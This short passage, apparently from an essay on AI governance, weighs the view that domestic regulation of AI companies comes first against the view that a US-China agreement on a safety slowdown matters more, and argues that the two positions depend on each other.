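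Analysts also disagree about whether to deal with companies or countries first. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons. Lifland thinks domestic rules can't do enough, because the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown that safety would require. The two views conflict less than they seem to. The United States would struggle to promise China a slowdown it had no legal power to impose on its own companies, and few American companies would accept a slowdown lasting years if Chinese ones were free to overtake them.
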